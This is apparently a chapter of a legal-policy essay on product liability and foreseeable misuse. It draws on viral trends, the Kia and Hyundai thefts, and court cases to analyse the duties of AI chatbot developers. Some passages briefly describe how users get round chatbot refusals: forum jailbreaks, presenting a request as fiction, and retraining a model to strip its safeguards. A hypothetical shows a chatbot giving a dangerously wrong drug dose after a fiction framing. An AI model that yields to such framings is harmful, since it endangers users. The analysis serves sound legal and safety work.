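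Counting posts can also mislead because some of them are warnings. According to the American Academy of Pediatrics, about a quarter of the posts researchers studied on the choking challenge, in which people cut off their own air to get high, tried to discourage viewers from trying it. These posts also had more views than the rest. A developer that used software to count mentions of a jailbreak could make the same mistake, since the count would include complaints about it.

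### Laundry pods before and after 2018

Laundry pods, small dissolvable packets of concentrated detergent, were injuring children long before teenagers ate them on camera. Most victims were toddlers who mistook the pods for sweets. US poison centres received more than 10,000 reports a year about children aged five and under. The American Association of Poison Control Centers counted 39 cases of deliberate exposure among people aged 13 to 19 in 2016 and 53 in 2017.

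The "Tide Pod challenge", named after a popular brand, took off at the start of 2018, and the association counted another 39 teenage cases in the first 15 days of January. At the 2017 rate there would have been about two:

53 × 15 ÷ 365 ≈ 2.2

Intense news coverage may have led to more calls, but it is unlikely to explain an increase to roughly 18 times the earlier rate. The trend made a rare misuse much more common, although the number of teenagers involved was still far below the number of toddlers. *Pediatric injuries and poisonings associated with detergent packets* reports that in Canadian hospital data for 2011 to 2023, pod poisonings as a share of all recorded injuries and poisonings peaked in 2015, before the trend.

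In the US, too, the number of children under six who swallowed pods peaked in 2015, the year ASTM International, a standards body, published a voluntary safety standard. It called for opaque containers that small children would struggle to open, and for a stronger film with a bitter taste. Parents were also becoming more aware of the danger, so we can't attribute the whole decline to the packaging. Eye injuries continued to rise in the US until at least 2018, and in Canada until 2022.

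These changes addressed toddlers' accidents. A 15-year-old can open a child-resistant tub, and someone performing for a camera may put up with a bitter taste. Warnings may deter that person even less. *The Role of Primary Care Physicians in Curtailing Harmful Social Media Trends*, an editorial on the challenge, argues that the certainty of harm was part of the attraction because it won participants status with an online audience. A manufacturer that has protected its product against one misuse therefore still has to consider whether the same measure works against another.

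### The Kia and Hyundai thefts

Between 2011 and 2022, Hyundai and its affiliate Kia sold millions of cars in the US without an immobiliser, a device that stops the engine from starting without a code from the right key. Immobilisers were standard on only 17% of their 2011 models, compared with 92% of other brands' models, according to *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* (2024) by IIHS, a US road-safety institute funded by insurers. In late 2020, teenagers in Milwaukee who called themselves the "Kia Boyz" began posting videos of how to start the cars with a USB cable.

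By the second half of 2023, the rate of theft claims for Hyundais and Kias was more than 11 times what it had been in early 2020, and more than eight times the rate for other brands. In Minnesota's Twin Cities, thieves took 384 Hyundais and Kias in 2021 and 3,293 in 2022, according to *Attorney General Ellison leads multistate settlement with Hyundai and Kia* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2025). The office linked the 2022 thefts in Minneapolis alone to five homicides and 265 road accidents.

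This is much stronger evidence of cause than the poison-centre figures, because other brands provide a comparison. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025) puts the two companies' theft claims close to the national average before 2020. The average for all manufacturers then stayed fairly flat while theirs soared. The videos also taught a method that exploited a particular weakness in these cars, the lack of an immobiliser. They may not explain the whole increase, since claims began to rise in mid-2020, a little before the Kia Boyz started posting. But the cars had had this weakness for years without attracting unusual numbers of thieves, until many more people knew about it.

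Seventeen US cities and towns sued Hyundai and Kia for what they had spent dealing with the thefts. In their *Motion to Dismiss Consolidated Governmental Entities Complaint*, the companies argued that the thieves' crimes were "unforeseeable superseding causes", meaning later events that break the link between a defendant's conduct and the harm. They also argued that nobody could have foreseen an unprecedented social media campaign against cars that met the federal anti-theft standard, and that they had no duty to protect local governments from other people's crimes.

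Judge James Selna of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California rejected these arguments in *In Re: Kia Hyundai Vehicle Theft Litigation* (2023). "Theft is the very foreseeable conduct that anti-theft devices specifically protect against," he wrote. The companies had relied on cases in which a car owner who left the keys inside was not liable for what a thief did next. Selna thought a manufacturer selling millions of cars without anti-theft technology was different. He also reasoned that the videos did not break the chain of causation, because the companies only had to foresee theft, not how people would learn to steal the cars. He was deciding only whether the case could continue, so he assumed the cities' allegations were true.

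Insurers sued separately for more than $1 billion that they said they owed to drivers. Selna let that claim continue too, and found it plausible that the missing devices had made thefts foreseeable, according to Claims Journal's *Hyundai, Kia Must Face Insurers’ Lawsuits over Vehicle Thefts* (2023). He put the fault "almost entirely on the Defendants" because the carmakers had decided whether to fit an anti-theft device, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kia, Hyundai Can’t Escape Insurers’ Claims Over Theft-Prone Cars*.

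On appeal, the cities won a partial victory in *City of Buffalo v. Hyundai Motor America, Inc* (2025). The Ninth Circuit, a federal court, held that negligence claims could proceed under the general law of Wisconsin and Ohio. It distinguished a duty to control criminals, which the companies did not have, from a duty to take care when designing a car. Judge Bridget Bade dissented, arguing that the federal standard deliberately lets manufacturers choose their own anti-theft technology, so states cannot in effect require immobilisers. The ruling may have done little for the Ohio cities, because eight days earlier the trial court had found that a state product liability law barred their negligence claims (Patti, 2025, *Ohio Law Bars Cities' Negligence Claims Against Hyundai, Kia*).

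New York law was less clear. In 2001 the state's highest court had held that gun manufacturers owed no duty to relatives of people killed with handguns, partly because there were so many possible claimants and so many steps between the manufacturer and the crime. In a separate order, the Ninth Circuit noted that the guns had worked as designed, whereas the cities called the cars' design flawed, and asked the New York court whether carmakers owed a duty. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had urged the court to say no, reports that the parties settled in April 2026. The question therefore remains open, and it is not established everywhere that a manufacturer must guard against a crime merely because it could foresee it.

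In September 2026 the Ninth Circuit revived the insurers' claims against the two South Korean parent companies (Santiago, 2026, *Appeals court reinstates insurer theft claims against Kia, Hyundai parents*). The ruling was about whether a California court could hear the claims, but it drew on the fact that the companies fitted immobilisers as standard to the same models in Canada. They evidently knew how to prevent this kind of theft long before any video appeared.

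In February 2023, Hyundai and Kia began offering a software update that stops a locked car from starting unless the key is in the ignition. The Highway Loss Data Institute compared cars with and without the update, adjusting for differences such as model, location and the driver's age. Cars with the update had 46% fewer theft claims but 50% more vandalism claims, probably because thieves broke in before finding that the car would not start. The update works only if the driver locks the car with the key fob, and some models could not receive it. Owners who install an update may also be more careful in other ways, so the software may not account for the whole drop in theft claims.

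Thefts of cars without the update fell as well, especially in late 2024. The institute suggests that thieves were losing interest in both makes as word of the fix spread. But in December 2024 the theft rate for cars eligible for the update was still about ten claims per 1,000 insured cars a year, compared with below three across all manufacturers.

In December 2025, 35 state attorneys general announced a settlement. The companies agreed to fit immobilisers to all future cars sold in the US and to offer owners of the affected models a free metal guard for the ignition, including those who already had the update. They put the possible cost of the guards at more than $500 million. They also agreed to pay up to $4.5 million to owners whose cars thieves had damaged and another $4.5 million towards the states' costs.

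### Suing the company that spread the video

Other lawsuits target the companies that showed people the videos. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, a mother sued after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting the "blackout challenge", a version of the choking challenge, which TikTok had recommended to her. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that Section 230, the US law that largely shields platforms from liability for users' posts, did not protect TikTok from claims over its own recommendations. In *Nazario v. ByteDance*, the mother of a 15-year-old who died riding on top of a New York subway train alleges that TikTok and Instagram steered him towards videos of the stunt. In 2025 a trial judge allowed claims against both platforms' owners to proceed.

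Such cases may now be harder to win in New York. In November 2026 the state's highest court upheld the dismissal of claims against social media companies over a 2022 mass shooting in Buffalo, according to WXXI News' *Appeals court upholds dismissal of social media claims* (2026).

A platform's responsibility depends on how it promoted the behaviour, while a manufacturer's depends on the product that people misused. TikTok played a part in the car thefts, but the carmakers sold the cars without immobilisers. No product designer could have prevented the blackout challenge. A company that runs both an AI tool and the platform where its results spread, like the company behind Grok and X, may be responsible for both the tool and the promotion.

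### What a trend proves

A developer, court or regulator can use the following points to judge a viral misuse:

- **Notice:** A widely seen video, a news report or a regulator's warning gives a date from which the developer should have known about the misuse. To show that it knew earlier, look for internal tests, complaints or a safeguard that it fitted to the same product elsewhere.
- **Likelihood of more cases:** Expect more if people can copy the stunt with things they already have and the weakness is still there, even if the platform has deleted the videos. Many successful copies by unconnected people are better evidence than one video with millions of views.
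- **Size of the increase:** Views, hashtags and headlines cannot supply this. Count incidents before and after the trend, and compare them with a similar product or a forecast. Check whether publicity has made people more likely to report.
- **Severity:** Use medical, police or insurance records. One well-documented death shows how bad the outcome can be, but not how often it happens. Include harm to bystanders, who may never have seen the video.

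## Deciding whether a misuse was foreseeable

Complaints, viral videos and a developer's own logs can show that people misuse a system, but a court or regulator must decide whether a reasonable developer would have expected it. US and European laws describe this test in similar words but differ slightly on which misuses count as foreseeable. American judges have worked out most of the detail in cases about ordinary products such as cologne and cars, and more recently in two cases about a phone app.

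### The American rule

US courts take much of their product law from the Restatements, compiled by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under the Second Restatement (1965), a manufacturer may assume that people will use its product normally unless it has special reason to expect otherwise. A shoemaker is not liable to a customer who insists on wearing shoes that are too small, and the maker of a cleaning fluid is not liable if the buyer splashes it into their eye. But some uses are predictable even though nobody designed the product for them. The maker of a chair can expect someone to stand on it, and the maker of a flammable robe can expect someone to wear it near a kitchen fire.

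The Third Restatement (1998) keeps this limit and applies it to both design and warnings. Under its official comments, a manufacturer can be liable for foreseeable misuse, alteration and modification, as In Compliance Magazine notes, but sellers don't have to guard against every conceivable abuse. In one example, a student climbs the back of a wooden chair to reach a high shelf, and the top bar snaps. The manufacturer is not liable, because although it has to plan for someone standing on the seat, it has no duty to make the back strong enough to climb.

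Judges decide the clear cases and leave to juries those on which reasonable people could disagree. Jurors get little guidance. Under the jury instruction in the New Mexico Supreme Court's *Foreseeable risk of injury; misuse* (2025), for example, a supplier is not liable if the injury came from a misuse it could not reasonably have foreseen. *In Compliance Magazine* lists cases from a treatise by the legal scholar David Owen in which courts disagreed about whether a manufacturer should foresee a youth rocking a drinks machine until it falls on him, or a child playing with a petrol can that has no child-proof cap. The magazine lists disabling a machine's safety device as foreseeable and throwing a beer bottle hard against a utility pole as unforeseeable.

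### Misuses that courts found foreseeable

In June 1969, two teenage girls in Maryland decided that a lit candle had no scent, so one of them, 15-year-old Randy Williams, poured Tigress cologne onto it just below the flame. The cologne, which was more than 80% alcohol, flared up and burned her friend Nancy Moran, who was standing nearby. The bottle carried no fire warning, although its maker, Fabergé, put one on the spray version. A jury found the company negligent and awarded Moran $27,000, but the trial judge set the verdict aside. In *Moran v. Williams* (1974), the Maryland Court of Special Appeals agreed with the judge. It asked whether Fabergé should have foreseen that two teenage girls would try to scent a burning candle by pouring cologne on it, and found no evidence that it should have.

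In *Moran v. Faberge* (1975), Maryland's highest court, the Court of Appeals, restored the verdict by asking more broadly whether the harm "fell within a general field of danger" that the company should have anticipated. Homes contain both cologne and flames, and Fabergé's staff knew that the two were dangerous together. Someone might light a cigarette beside an open bottle, or knock the bottle onto a candle. The company did not have to foresee exactly how the cologne would reach the flame. The jury could consider Tigress's 27 years without an accident, but that record did not settle the case. Moran's case was stronger because the precaution, printing a few more words on the label, would have cost almost nothing.

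Judge O'Donnell dissented. He accepted that a company need not foresee the exact sequence of events, but pointed out that the manufacturers in earlier cases had reason to expect the use itself. One maker of furniture polish knew of 32 young children who had drunk its product. Fabergé knew about the danger but had no record of anyone pouring cologne on a candle.

Ford's sales strategy for the Mercury Cougar made it likely that people would drive the car faster than its tyres could safely go. In 1976 Shelby Leleux was driving a new Cougar at over 100 miles per hour on a Louisiana back road when the tread came off a rear tyre. He died, and his passenger was seriously injured. Goodyear had designed and tested the tyres for a maximum safe speed of about 85 miles per hour, and Ford knew that the car could exceed its tyres' safe speed. In the owner's manual, Ford told drivers that continuous driving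 above 90 miles per hour required high-speed tyres, but not whether the car had them.

Ford argued that driving so fast was an illegal misuse. In *Lebouef v. Goodyear Tire & Rubber Company* (1980), the Fifth Circuit replied that such speeds were "to be readily expected" in a car with a 425-horsepower engine that was meant to appeal to young drivers. The court said it would be "blinking reality" to hold that Ford could not have expected buyers to break the speed limit. It also found that the general danger of speeding was obvious to the driver, but the danger that the tread would come off was not. A developer could likewise expect users to know that chatbots make mistakes, but not that a particular safeguard weakens after a hundred messages.

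The ruling is more useful for its reasoning than as a statement of current Louisiana law. At the time, "normal use" covered every reasonably foreseeable use. A 1988 statute replaced that term with "reasonably anticipated use", meaning use that a manufacturer should expect of ordinary people in the same circumstances. Federal courts have read the new term more narrowly than the old one.

The two app cases concern Snapchat's Speed Filter, which let users display their speed on a photo or video. In September 2015 Christal McGee drove into the back of Wentworth Maynard's car at 107 miles per hour. According to his lawsuit, she had just told her passengers that she was trying to reach 100 to post it on Snapchat. In May 2017 three young men in Wisconsin died when their car left the road at about 113 miles per hour, minutes after one of them had used the filter. The parents of two of them sued the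 app's owner, Snap.

The parents alleged that many users believed Snapchat would reward them for recording 100 miles per hour or more, and that news articles, an online petition, at least three accidents and at least one other lawsuit had given Snap ample notice before the crash. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held only that Section 230, the platforms' liability shield, did not protect Snap from a claim about the app's own design. It did not decide whether the misuse was foreseeable. The trial judge then considered whether Snapchat's speed filter could have caused the crash. The law professor Eric Goldman reports in *Does Snapchat's Speed Filter Cause Car Accidents?* that the judge saw "realistically no purpose" for the filter except to encourage people to travel fast and record it. Snap suggested that people could use it while jogging or riding a Ferris wheel. The judge found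 this highly implausible and called it "extremely foreseeable" that young people would record themselves speeding.

In *Maynard v. Snapchat, Inc.* (2022), the Georgia Supreme Court held that, under Georgia law, a manufacturer's duty to take care in designing a product covers every reasonably foreseeable risk, no matter who uses the product or whether they use it properly. The court rejected a lower court's ruling that manufacturers never have to design against a third party's intentional and wrongful misuse. The user's conduct still matters, because it may make the harm harder to foresee or may count as its only legal cause.

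Snap pointed to its pop-up warning, "Please, DO NOT Snap and drive", but the court listed that warning among the allegations suggesting that Snap could foresee the danger. An AI developer whose usage policy forbids a specific misuse could face the same argument. Courts should not give this argument too much weight, or companies will keep quiet about risks. The Georgia judges also noted that Snap may have released new versions of its software after learning how people used the filter. For a product that changes after release, the relevant knowledge may therefore include what the company learned after launch.

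Justice Bethel dissented, arguing that a manufacturer needs to anticipate only lawful uses. Justice Warren found his argument "intuitively appealing" but "completely devoid of legal authority". In both Snapchat cases, the judges had to assume the allegations were true, so the rulings did not establish that Snap was liable.

### Misuses that courts found too remote

In February 1993 terrorists exploded a bomb under the World Trade Center in New York, killing six people. They had made it from ammonium nitrate, urea and nitric acid, and had allegedly bought the first two as ordinary fertiliser. The Port Authority, which owned the building, sued the fertiliser manufacturers.

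The complaint alleged that manufacturers had reason to know their fertiliser could be used in bombs and had a cheap way to prevent it. Anti-war protesters had used ammonium nitrate to bomb a building at the University of Wisconsin. Britain and Ireland had restricted such fertilisers after terrorist bombings, and Peru had banned sales of both chemicals in 1992 because guerrillas were using them in explosives. In 1968, an inventor had patented a way to make ammonium nitrate fertiliser non-detonable by adding a small amount of another fertiliser, at little extra cost. Any manufacturer could have used the method for free since 1985.

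The Third Circuit's *Port Authority of New York and New Jersey v. Arcadian Corp* (1999) nevertheless upheld the dismissal of the case. Under New Jersey law, a misuse must be *objectively* foreseeable, meaning that the industry's general experience would lead a manufacturer to anticipate it, regardless of what the particular company knew. The court thought an attack like this was only a "remote or theoretical possibility", given a few scattered incidents over 50 years. It also stressed that the fertiliser was not explosive until the terrorists mixed it with other chemicals. Under New York law, a manufacturer is not liable for dangers that arise only because someone has substantially altered its product, even if the alteration was foreseeable.

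The Third Circuit's finding on foreseeability is the weakest part of its reasoning. Several governments had considered the misuse likely enough to legislate against it. The court also relied on a 1998 ruling that fertiliser manufacturers could not have foreseen the Oklahoma City bombing, which happened two years after the World Trade Center attack. If each bombing is unforeseeable despite the one before, courts are deciding these cases on something other than foreseeability. The Third Circuit came close to admitting this when it quoted New Jersey's highest court: "Fairness, not foreseeability alone, is the test." The Third Circuit thought it would be "grossly unfair" to make fertiliser companies prevent terrorism.

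Judge Hoeveler agreed with the result but warned that both rulings rested largely on the unforeseeability of the crime, which he called a "slender and temporal reed". Further attacks, and manufacturers' failure to use available safeguards, might eventually create a duty. A developer that relies on *Arcadian* today may therefore find that a court considers similar misuse foreseeable.

*Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson*, a 1988 case that the Third Circuit discusses, raised a similar issue about product tampering. Someone had put cyanide into capsules of the painkiller Tylenol and returned them to a shop's shelves, as had also happened four years earlier. The victim's side argued that solid caplets would have been harder to poison, but the court held that manufacturers had no duty to design their products to frustrate criminal tampering. According to the lead opinion in *Maynard*, it also mattered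 that nobody could make such medicines completely tamper-proof and that the FDA had accepted capsules in tamper-resistant packaging.

*Modisette v. Apple* (2018) is the closest contrast to the Snapchat cases. A driver using FaceTime, Apple's video-calling app, crashed into a family's car, and the family argued that Apple should have disabled the app for drivers. A California court disagreed because Apple had done nothing to induce the driver's recklessness. In *Maynard*, the lead opinion distinguished Snap from Apple on this ground, although a majority of the judges did not join that part.

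### What separates the cases

Whether a misuse was foreseeable depends a good deal on its **likelihood**. Young people often speed in powerful cars, and cologne often comes near a flame, but almost everyone who buys fertiliser uses it on a field. A misuse can be foreseeable even if it probably won't happen. In Georgia, it is enough that a careful person would not take the risk. For an AI developer with a very large number of users, likelihood depends on whether a court considers a single user or the whole business. Conversations about suicide are rare among ChatGPT's users, but OpenAI has so many users that it deals with such conversations routinely.

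Notice of earlier misuse does not by itself decide whether a misuse was foreseeable. Snap allegedly had plenty of notice, but so did the makers of fertiliser and Tylenol, who won their cases. Fabergé lost even though there had been no earlier accidents, because it understood the chemistry of its product. Similarly, a developer can foresee a misuse without reports of injuries if its tests have already exposed the weakness.

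The cases differ most clearly in whether the company encouraged the misuse. Ford sold the Cougar partly on its power, and Snap's Speed Filter gave users a reason to show off their speed. Apple and the fertiliser companies did nothing comparable. In Compliance Magazine adds that a manufacturer can also make misuse more likely by showing people using the product unsafely in advertisements, or by designing it so awkwardly that people alter it. A companion chatbot that tells lonely users it will always be there for them is more like the Speed Filter than FaceTime. If somebody confides in a plain office assistant, its developer can more plausibly argue that it did nothing to encourage this, unless it advertised the assistant as a good listener.

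**Effort** matters too, particularly when the user has to change the product. A driver only has to press the accelerator to speed, whereas the bombers had to obtain several chemicals and turn them into a weapon. Using a jailbreak copied from a forum takes hardly any more effort than speeding, and the chatbot then produces the harmful answer. Someone who downloads a model and retrains it to remove its safeguards has done something closer to what the bombers did. The model's developer could cite New York's rule on substantial alteration. The injured person would reply that removing the safeguards cost little and that the method was widely known. That argument would help in a state that follows New Jersey's approach, but perhaps not in New York.

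A **third party's crime** does not automatically rule out a claim against the company whose product was misused. McGee pleaded no contest to a criminal charge over the crash, but Maynard could still sue Snap, and Judge Selna let the claims against Kia and Hyundai proceed despite the thieves' crimes. Courts are more reluctant to allow such claims when the crime is extreme and unrelated to the product's purpose.

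In *Snapchat May Have a Duty Not to Design Dangerous Software*, Goldman criticises the Georgia ruling for exposing internet services to liability "when criminals inevitably misuse their tools". Inevitable misuse is foreseeable, so the foreseeability requirement gives such companies little protection. They have to rely on other limits on liability, such as whether the product caused the harm and whether a safer design was practical. Under the lead opinion in *Maynard*, those limits are sufficient. Justice Warren was less comfortable with them, because a company may have to pay for years of litigation before it can prove an obvious point about causation.

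### How European law words the test

Article 3(13) of the EU's AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and three other articles require providers of high-risk systems to address it. Under Article 9, a provider must estimate the risks of such misuse and take measures against them, but only if it can reasonably reduce them through design, development or technical information. Article 13 requires instructions that describe the foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Under Article 14, human oversight must also aim to limit the risks of misuse. A general chatbot is not automatically a high-risk system, so these duties do not cover every use of one.

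The new Product Liability Directive governs compensation and covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Its test is whether a product offers the safety that people are entitled to expect. Under Article 7, courts must consider the product's "reasonably foreseeable use". The article does not mention misuse, but a recital in the directive's explanatory preamble includes some misuse in the phrase. According to the same recital, a company cannot make a defective product safe merely by adding a warning.

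Engineers have their own definition of foreseeable misuse in ISO 12100, the international standard for machine safety. The American ANSI B11 standard for machine tools, which In Compliance Magazine quotes, also refers to "readily predictable human behavior".

| Rule | Wording | Where the limit lies |
|---|---|---|
| Third Restatement (US) | Uses that a seller can reasonably be expected to foresee | Excludes unreasonable modes of use |
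| AI Act, Article 3(13) | Use outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems" | The behaviour or interaction must be foreseeable; no express exception for unreasonable or criminal users |
| Product Liability Directive | "Reasonably foreseeable use", including misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances" | Excludes misuse that is foreseeable but unreasonable |
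| ISO 12100 (machinery) | Use "not intended by the designer" that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour" | The behaviour must be easy to predict |

The machinery standard is the most practical for a design team because it lists the kinds of behaviour to look for, including lapses of concentration, reflexes when something goes wrong, taking the easiest route through a task, and pressure to keep a machine running. A lawyer who files a chatbot's draft without checking the citations, for example, is taking the easiest route. The list is much less useful for predicting what users who mean to cause harm will do.

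The wordings of the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive could lead to different answers for an adult who spends an hour getting round a chatbot's refusals. This behaviour is easy to predict, so the AI Act's definition would probably cover it if the chatbot were part of a high-risk system. Under the Directive, the developer could concede that it foresaw this but argue that the behaviour was unreasonable. The recital's examples, a machine operator who loses concentration and the behaviour of children, are much easier to excuse. The developer's argument would be weaker if the user were 14, because the recital mentions children.

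The AI Act's definition is also the only one of the four that expressly covers interaction with other systems. A provider may therefore have to consider what happens when another company's AI agent, rather than a person, gives instructions that the provider's system was not built to handle.

### Why off-label use follows a different rule

US drug and device regulation uses a maker's knowledge differently, to help determine a product's intended uses and therefore which uses need FDA approval or authorisation. Under an exception for off-label medicine, a maker's knowledge that an approved drug or authorised device is used in a new way does not by itself make that use an intended one. Older versions of the rules required a manufacturer that knew of such a use to provide adequate labelling for it. The FDA deleted that requirement in 2021 and added the present exception. Without the exception,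 a company could be in breach of the law simply because doctors found a new use for its drug.

In a product liability case, the same knowledge counts against the company. A manufacturer that learns of a dangerous off-label use may have to warn about it, even though the approved use has not changed. Popper and Adler defend this approach in *The Misuse of Product Misuse*. They argue that if people use a product in a reasonably foreseeable way, the fact that the maker intended a different use should not defeat a claim for damages or restrict what the US Consumer Product Safety Commission can do.

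A chatbot developer might therefore have to make its product's medical answers safer even if the product is not a medical device. Logs full of questions about drug doses would be strong evidence that the use was foreseeable, but weaker evidence of what the developer intended. The off-label exception would not stop the FDA from considering the logs as evidence of intent.

### How broadly to describe the misuse

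Whether a misuse counts as foreseeable often depends on how it is described. The two Maryland courts disagreed about Nancy Moran's injury largely because they described it differently. Hardly anyone would predict that a teenager would try to scent a candle with cologne, but the risk that cologne might come near a flame is obvious to almost anyone.

The problem is worse with AI, because a long conversation with a chatbot is almost never the same twice. In *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) point out that an AI system's behaviour depends partly on chance and changes as the user interacts with it. They conclude that it may be impossible to separate the user's contribution from the machine's, and would replace the search for causes in such cases with strict or no-fault liability. Courts have not gone that far. But if courts required developers to foresee the exact conversation,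 developers would escape responsibility for nearly everything. At the other extreme, every chatbot developer, like every library, can foresee that someone will seek dangerous advice.

Suppose a man who takes prescription sleeping pills asks a general-purpose chatbot how many he can safely take with whisky. It refuses and tells him to ask a pharmacist. He then says he is writing a novel and one of his characters needs to know. The chatbot gives a number that is much too high, and he ends up in intensive care.

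Whether the misuse was foreseeable depends on how specifically it is described. The developer's lawyer might say that nobody could have foreseen that this man would pretend to be writing a novel to get an answer about these pills, and that the model would get the number wrong. If the court accepts that description, the man loses, as Moran did in the lower court. His own lawyer might say that people will obviously ask chatbots for dangerous advice. He would then win on foreseeability, but so would almost anyone whom a chatbot had harmed, and the developer would not learn what it should have built.

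A better description is that people will ask about doses of medicine, and that some will present the question as fiction when the chatbot refuses. Anthropic found questions about medication doses in its logs, and Grosse and Ebert's survey showed that pushing back against a refusal is normal. Presenting a request as fiction is one of the best-known ways to push back, and the parents in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, allege something similar. A reasonable developer should have expected the misuse under this description. The description also suggests the precaution of treating a real drug dose as medical information even when the user calls it fiction.

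This description works because it includes only details that affect the precaution. It did not matter how the cologne reached the flame, because a fire warning would have covered a spilled bottle as well as a poured one. It also does not matter whether the man claimed to be writing a novel or a film script. It would matter if he had removed the safeguards from his own copy of the model, because a better refusal by the developer's chatbot would then have made no difference. This is a rule of thumb, not settled law, but it fits the higher court's reasoning in *Moran*.

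A developer could object that, after any accident, a clever lawyer can describe the misuse in a way that makes it seem foreseeable. This objection can be checked against documents written before the accident. If the developer's safety tests already had a category for medical questions disguised as fiction, the injured man's lawyer did not invent it. The objection is much stronger if neither the developer nor anyone else in the industry had thought of the category.

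### Hindsight

Juries consider whether a misuse was foreseeable only after it has happened. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In a 1995 experiment, the legal scholars Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski gave people evidence about the risk of a flood. Some decided beforehand whether a city should pay for an extra precaution, and about three-quarters thought a flood was too unlikely to justify it. Others learned that the city had not taken the precaution and that a flood had followed. Most of them found the city negligent, and warning people about the bias did not remove it.

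Hindsight bias is a serious objection to letting juries decide what a developer should have foreseen, and the phrase "reasonably foreseeable" does little to answer it. The best reply is that courts can rely on evidence from before the accident, such as a petition, crash report or internal test, which can't be a product of hindsight. The bias is therefore most dangerous in a case like Moran's, where the company had no earlier accidents to learn from, and less dangerous in a case like *Lemmon*, if the parents could prove that the company had notice, as they alleged.

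A clean record can also protect a company. In Compliance Magazine suggests that the absence of a particular misuse over time is probably the best evidence that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. This evidence is stronger for a cologne that has been on sale for 27 years than for a new chatbot, which has had little time to build up a record.

The law of evidence also gives developers some protection. *When Must Manufacturers Anticipate Product Misuse?*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains that changes a company makes after learning of a misuse are not admissible to prove that the original design or warning was defective. A developer can therefore improve a safeguard after an accident without giving the injured person evidence of a defect. In US federal courts, however, if the developer disputes that a safer design was feasible, the injured person may use the change to show that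 it was.

Predictions made before a launch are biased too, because a company has commercial reasons to think that a misuse is unlikely, and the employees who disagree may not make the decision. A court that corrected only for hindsight bias would favour companies that had avoided looking for problems.

### Questions for a new case

A court, regulator or safety team can take the questions in this order:

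1. What did the user do, what did the system do in response, and what kind of harm followed? Leave out any detail that would not have changed the precaution.
2. Was this really misuse? Compare the use with the developer's advertising, examples and design as well as its terms of service. If the developer promoted the use, it has to make the system reasonably safe for it.
3. Which law applies? A misuse that is foreseeable but unreasonable may fall outside the Product Liability Directive, and New York may excuse a manufacturer if someone has substantially altered the product.
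4. What evidence existed before the harm? Use dated tests, logs, complaints, news reports and the experience of similar products. For a system that the developer still updates, include what it learned after launch.
5. How many people were likely to misuse the system in this way, and how badly could it hurt someone? Count people as well as percentages.
6. Did the developer make the misuse more attractive or easier, for example with a reward, a feature that had little other use, or a safeguard that it knew to be weak?
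7. How much skill, time and alteration did the misuse take? Judge this by what the typical user had to do, not by what the person who invented the method had to do.
8. If someone committed a crime, was it one that the product made easier or that its safeguards existed to prevent? The more remote the crime is from anything the product does, the stronger the developer's case.
9. Would a careful person who knew only the evidence from question 4 have taken the risk seriously? If so, the misuse was foreseeable, and the next step is to ask whether a safer design was worth its cost.

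## Deciding whether the design has to change

A company can foresee a misuse and still have no duty to design against it. A knife manufacturer knows that some buyers will cut themselves and that a few will attack somebody, but a knife too blunt to hurt anyone would not cut food either. Similarly, a chatbot that refused every question about medicines would never help anyone overdose, but it would also not help a parent who wants to know how much paracetamol a feverish child can have. A court therefore needs to know what the developer could have built instead, how much harm that would have prevented and what users would have lost.

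### Two tests for a defective design

US courts mostly make this comparison through the *risk-utility test*, which the Third Restatement builds into its definition of a design defect. The injured person has to identify a safer alternative that was feasible when the company supplied the product, even if nobody had sold it yet. Courts also weigh the alternative's drawbacks, including a higher price, lost functions and new dangers. A narrow exception to the need for an alternative covers products so dangerous and so nearly useless that no reasonable company would sell them.

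The alternative designs proposed in the chatbot lawsuits are fairly concrete. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026) mentions firm refusals of self-harm content and automatic disengagement in a crisis. The plaintiffs allege that such designs were available and that companies left them out or withdrew them for business reasons. Arnold & Porter, a law firm writing from the defence side, expects these claims to depend more on evidence of feasible alternatives than on general complaints about engagement. That seems right, and it means that any new dangers an alternative creates have to count too. A chatbot that ends the conversation when someone mentions suicide may leave that person alone at the worst moment. A design that stays in the conversation and brings in a crisis line would be a better alternative to propose.

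Under the older *consumer-expectations test*, from the Second Restatement, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. This works well for a bottle that explodes in someone's hand but less well for a chatbot, because few people have a settled idea of how safe its three-hundredth reply should be. California, where several of the suits against OpenAI are pending, uses both tests. Jurors there can rely on consumer expectations only if people know from everyday experience how safely the product should perform. Otherwise they weigh risks against benefits, and once the injured person has shown that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. According to NYU Law's *Product Liability Law in the Age of AI*, most courts have now built risk-utility analysis into the consumer-expectations framework, so the two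 tests often involve the same evidence.

Mark Geistfeld, a New York University law professor who works on the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, thinks the choice of test still matters a great deal for safeguards. His July 2026 article, summarized in The ALI Adviser, starts from the Third Restatement's view that a product malfunctions when it departs from what its manufacturer intended. An airbag that inflates when its sensors register the physical triggers the carmaker intended has not malfunctioned, even if a passenger is still hurt. AI developers, by contrast, usually write safety measures as goals, such as "filter harmful content", so every harmful answer that gets through departs from what they intended. A company is strictly liable for malfunctions, however careful it was. A developer that adds an imperfect filter could therefore face liability because of the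 filter, which Geistfeld calls a "perfection tax".

Geistfeld's solution is to return to consumer expectations. People who have been adequately warned don't expect a filter to catch everything, so a single miss would not prove a defect. The injured person would have to show that the filter performed more dangerously than consumers expected. In an earlier paper, reviewed on the legal scholarship site Jotwell, he argued that courts had been applying this kind of implied promise to designs all along, whereas the Third Restatement treats strict liability for designs as negligence under another name.

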